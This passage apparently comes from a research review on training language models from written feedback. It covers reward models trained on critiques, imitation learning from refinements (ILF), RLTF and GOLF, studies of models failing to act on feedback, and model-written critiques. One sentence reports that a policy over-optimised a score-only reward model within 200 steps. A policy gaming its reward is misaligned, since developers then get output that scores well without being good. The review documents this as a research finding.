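| Finetuning on a smaller set of critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
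| Finetuning on a larger set of critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Prompting helped little. A scoring guide was no better than the plain instructions for Haiku. It helped Qwen in the first round, but rewriting it after later rounds added little. Putting a few of the expert's critiques in the prompt as examples also mostly failed, although choosing separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35%.

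Finetuning on the critiques worked much better, but the first batch had to contain thousands, because a small number made Qwen's grading agree less with the expert's. Collecting new critiques in later rounds also helped. When Ye and Benton restarted Qwen's training from scratch, the reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy's stories, did not.

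One variant used the expert's comments without the scores. The reward model read a comment on a story and wrote its own assessment and score, then learned to produce such assessments without seeing the comment. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as did training on the same amount of data with both comments and scores.

A reward model trained to predict only the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest Qwen run, over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. The lack of written feedback may explain this, but so may the model's form. It produced a number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment first, and reasoning before scoring may itself make a reward model harder to exploit. A fairer test would be to train a model that writes its own assessment but learns only from the expert's scores.

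Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method with one or two random seeds, though they report that the methods differed more from each other than repeated runs did. They also measured savings in samples rather than hours of an expert's time.

The most important limitation is that the expert was a language model. Although its scores varied by 4 or 5 points when it regraded the same story, it followed a fixed set of instructions and wrote long, explicit critiques that never left a request like "make it more formal" unexplained. Feedback from human experts would be harder to interpret and would also vary from one expert to another.

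## Imitation learning from Language Feedback: rewriting answers instead of learning a reward

ILF also uses a language model to interpret people's comments, but the model uses each comment to write a better answer rather than to produce a reward. The policy then learns to imitate that answer.

In the wedding example, the policy writes a summary that gives the date as 21 June, and a person comments that the wedding is on 12 June. A second model, the refiner, receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes several refinements. A scoring model picks the refinement that follows the comment best. The developer then finetunes the policy to write this refinement from the post alone. People can then comment on the new policy's summaries to start another cycle.

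A refinement can carry information that Text2Grad's rewards lose. It contains the right date, and if the comment was about an omission, it can contain the missing text.

### The objective and the score behind it

Let x be the post, y₀ the original summary, f the comment and y* the selected refinement. ILF trains the policy π to maximise the average over all posts of

log π(y*|x)

This is ordinary supervised finetuning. Scheurer and colleagues derive it from a more ambitious goal, a policy that produces each summary with probability proportional to exp(kR), where R is the summary's quality and k sets how strongly the policy favours quality. Training towards that goal means weighting each refinement by its ideal probability divided by the probability that commenting and rewriting would produce it. Nobody can compute the second probability, so Scheurer and colleagues assume it is the same for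 every refinement, which makes the weights proportional to exp(kR). If two refinements score 0.9 and 0.8, the better one gets 2.7 times the weight at k = 10 and about 22,000 times the weight at k = 100. As k grows without limit, only the best refinement keeps any weight.

ILF still needs R to choose between refinements, even though it fits no reward model to human judgements. For programs, Chen and colleagues used unit tests. Summaries have no such test, so Scheurer and colleagues asked FeedME, a version of GPT-3 finetuned to follow instructions, whether each refinement incorporated the feedback. They scored the refinement as P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)], averaged over five wordings of the question.

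Human evaluators preferred this selector's choice to a randomly chosen refinement only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. Picking the longest refinement did better, at 65%. The question is also flawed because it tests whether the refinement follows the comment. If the comment is wrong, the selector favours refinements that repeat the mistake.

### Results on summaries

The summarisation results come from GPT-3-era models and are now mainly of historical interest. FeedME wrote the original summaries and five refinements of each. Evaluators preferred the selected refinement to the original 69.1% of the time, a randomly chosen refinement 63.9% of the time, and a rewrite made without a comment 59.4% of the time. About half of the improvement over 50% therefore came from asking for a rewrite, and the comment and the selector each contributed about a quarter.

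The comment mattered more for fixing the fault the person had pointed out. Selected refinements included the comment's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for rewrites made without the comment.

Scheurer and colleagues then finetuned GPT-3 on 5,000 selected refinements and had evaluators compare its summaries with human-written ones.

| Method | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
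| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on FeedME's original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF plus a comparison-trained reward model, best-of-64 | 50.8% |

The first four figures have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over human summaries could be due to chance, although ILF also led with 100 and 1,000 examples. Surprisingly, ILF kept up even though the human summaries were better than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier to imitate because GPT-3 already assigned them a higher probability than human summaries.

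The 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation against different summaries. The finetuned model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on comparisons picked one. Using the same reward model to pick from 64 FeedME summaries, without ILF, beat ILF alone. The test favored the reward model, because ILF alone wrote only one summary per post. Still, comments had not made comparisons redundant, and the best system used both.

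An earlier version of the experiment, from 2022, seemed to need far less data. ILF beat FeedME with only 100 comments, whereas in 2023 it did worse than FeedME with the same number. The researchers wrote the 2022 comments themselves and often stated what the new summary should contain, so these comments were closer to corrections than ordinary comments are. The 2023 comments came from many crowdworkers and varied much more. Scheurer and colleagues think this difference in comments may explain much of the difference in results, and their tests of methods for selecting refinements support them. In 2022 they picked the refinement whose text was most similar to the comment, which works if the comment describes the ideal summary. On the crowdworkers' comments, that method did no better than chance.

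### Results on programs

Chen and colleagues' policy was CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. Given a faulty program, a comment and one worked example, it initially produced a working program only 2% of the time. They therefore finetuned a copy as a refiner on 44 human corrections, each paired with the faulty program and the comment, which raised the rate to 19%. With 30 attempts per task, the refiner solved 78 of 128 tasks, and they trained the policy on one working program for each solved task.

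The table gives two pass rates on 100 new tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Finetuning data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs supplied with the tasks | 22% | 63% |
| Human corrections | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

The gap between refinements and human corrections is small for a test of 100 tasks, but the gap between refinements and reference programs is more convincing. Chen and colleagues found more programs to which the model assigned very low probability among the reference programs, and suspect that this made them harder to learn from. A repaired version of the model's own program stays closer to what the model would write.

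ILF still needed corrections here, because the refiner was trained on 44 of them. The refiner also produced fewer working programs as the comments covered more bugs, so the most informative comments were the hardest to use. A stronger model may not need this training. Chen and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as refiners and concluded that prompting an existing model is often enough.

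### What ILF throws away

ILF discards the comment once the refiner has used it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that learn from language and orders them by how much of the language they keep during training. They range from methods that train the model with the full comment in its context to methods that reduce a judgement to a single preference.

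ALT (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*) trains a model to write an answer given both the prompt and the comment that the answer received. A user can then put "Excellent" before the prompt to request an excellent answer. On Reddit summaries, ALT matched PPO with about a fifth of the training prompts. However, the comments were five fixed labels, from "Horrible" to "Excellent", based on a reward model's scores. When GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments instead, the trained model was no better than the one it started from.

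With ILF, the model also learns nothing from failed refinements. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, show this by treating ILF-style finetuning as a special case of reinforcement learning. In their setup, called RLTF, the policy answers a prompt, receives a comment and tries again. ILF-style finetuning multiplies each training step by the second answer's reward, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

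Their first method, self-distillation, weights each second answer by its reward minus the average reward of the policy's first attempts. If two of eight first attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. A successful second answer then gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more probable as a first answer, while a failed one gets −0.25 and becomes less probable. If the method subtracted the average of the second answers instead, and the comments were so good that every second answer succeeded, every weight would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

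In their second method, feedback modelling, the policy learns to predict the critic's comment on an answer, alongside reinforcement learning. This lets the policy learn even when every attempt fails.

The table shows how well the policy did on its first attempt, without any comment. Knights and Knaves are puzzles about who is lying, and MATH500 is a set of competition math problems.

| Task | Before training | RL on rewards alone | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
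|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 6% | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| MATH500 | 38% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Story writing (score out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are large on puzzles and stories but modest on mathematics. The content of the comments mattered, since self-distillation did worse when they indicated only whether the answer was correct. But the comments came from Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, so part of the gain may be knowledge passed from a strong model to a weak one. The experiments also don't show how well the methods would work with comments from people.

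In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use rewrites mainly where ordinary reinforcement learning stalls. Their method, GOLF, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It combines all the failed answers and their critiques into one new prompt, and the policy writes refinements in response. If every original answer failed, GOLF replaces one of them with a successful refinement.

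This helps because the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If eight answers all score 0, none differs from the average and the policy learns nothing. If one of the eight is a successful refinement that scores 1, the average is 1/8, so the refinement gets a weight of 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8.

GOLF needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps to match reinforcement learning that used only scores. It probably saved less computation than that, because it also generates a set of refinements at each step. Its final average score on general chat and writing tests beat the best alternative by 9 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2 for Qwen-3-8B. Here too, Qwen3-235B supplied both the critiques and the scores.

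### When the rewrite ignores the comment

All of these methods depend on a model's ability to act on a comment. In 2023, only the largest GPT-3 models could do this at all. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time when asked to remove particular offensive words, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time.

Later models are far better, but they still fail on hard problems. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions with known answers. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback.

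Jiang and colleagues attribute 63–100% of Claude 3.7's remaining errors, depending on the test and whether it used extended thinking, to "feedback resistance", where the comment was sound but the model didn't apply it. They found no link between this resistance and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions. Making a model avoid its earlier wrong answers helped but did not eliminate the problem. The term "resistance" may be misleading because the category doesn't distinguish models that disregard a comment from models that can't do what it requires.

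*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) told models which items on a checklist their answers had failed. After four rounds of this feedback, the share of Claude Opus 4.1's answers that met every item rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 79.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 1.4% to 30.1%. Without feedback, models barely improved. When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, they fixed those items and struggled with the rest.

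The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues based many of their checklists on reference answers, so an item could state part of what the answer needed, much as the researchers' own comments did in 2022. Jiang and colleagues instead hid the answer, so the model had to work it out.

Newer models still make some basic mistakes when revising answers from feedback. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 played a strength coach for women and should have declined a request from a player on a men's team. When told this, it changed other parts of its answer and failed the same criterion on all five attempts. Other revisions fixed the stated fault but introduced an error in a part that had been right, and some were identical to the failed attempt.

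Such repetition may occur partly because the failed attempt is in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that call software tools. When the prompt contained a failed call, the models wrote exactly the same call in 19% of cases, although they had never chosen it beforehand. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the prompt, regardless of the error message. An ILF refiner also has the faulty answer in its prompt, and NVIDIA's editing model had a similar copying problem.

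Models can also follow feedback too readily. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested chemistry models by telling them their answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. With ILF, a mistaken comment could therefore turn a good answer into a bad training example.

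Training can improve how well a model uses feedback. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reaching the right answer over several rounds of hints from a teacher. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard mathematics problems with feedback, and the skill carried over to coding and puzzles. The paper also shows why mathematics is the easier case. When a user wrote "be concise" after a long answer, one leading model shortened the answer, while another left it unchanged and promised to be concise from then on. As with "make it more formal", it was hard to know what the comment applied to.

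### When models write the comments

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is an early example of using a model's comments instead of people's. In its first stage, a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles, revises the answers and then trains on the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues describe this as ILF with comments written by a model. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they do it once, in the principles, instead of commenting on each answer.

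The obvious advantage of model-written feedback is that it saves people's time. RLTF and GOLF need comments on the policy's attempts throughout training, which would be impractical if a person had to spend several minutes on each one. Ye and Benton's reward models also learned from a model's critiques.

In the early code experiments, when an older OpenAI model wrote both the comments and the refinements, the trained policy's pass@1 was 19–25%, no better than the 26% without finetuning. Using up to 200 tasks did not close the gap with ILF. The model's comments were less often correct or relevant than people's and covered fewer bugs. However, the experiment also replaced the refiner, so the comments may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

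A critic with no advantage over the model it criticises may miss the same faults, a risk that Tayal and colleagues also stress. One remedy is to use a stronger critic. Klissarov and colleagues could instead use the same model as teacher and student, because the teacher had seen the solution or the test results, but that works only where someone already has the answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested for shared blind spots by planting errors in answers. Gemini 3 Flash chose between two rewrites by a smaller model, only one of which fixed the error. It chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix without a comment, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with one.

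They also took complaints from real conversations and kept those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint, and in 70% when it tried to improve the answer without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. But when only the complaint-based rewrite resolved the issue, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that rewrite only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

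Unlike that judge, which had not seen the complaint, ILF's selector sees the comment, but this may not be enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged which issues were resolved, this time with access to the complaint, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa was 0.81 on the planted errors, where the comment explicitly stated the fix.
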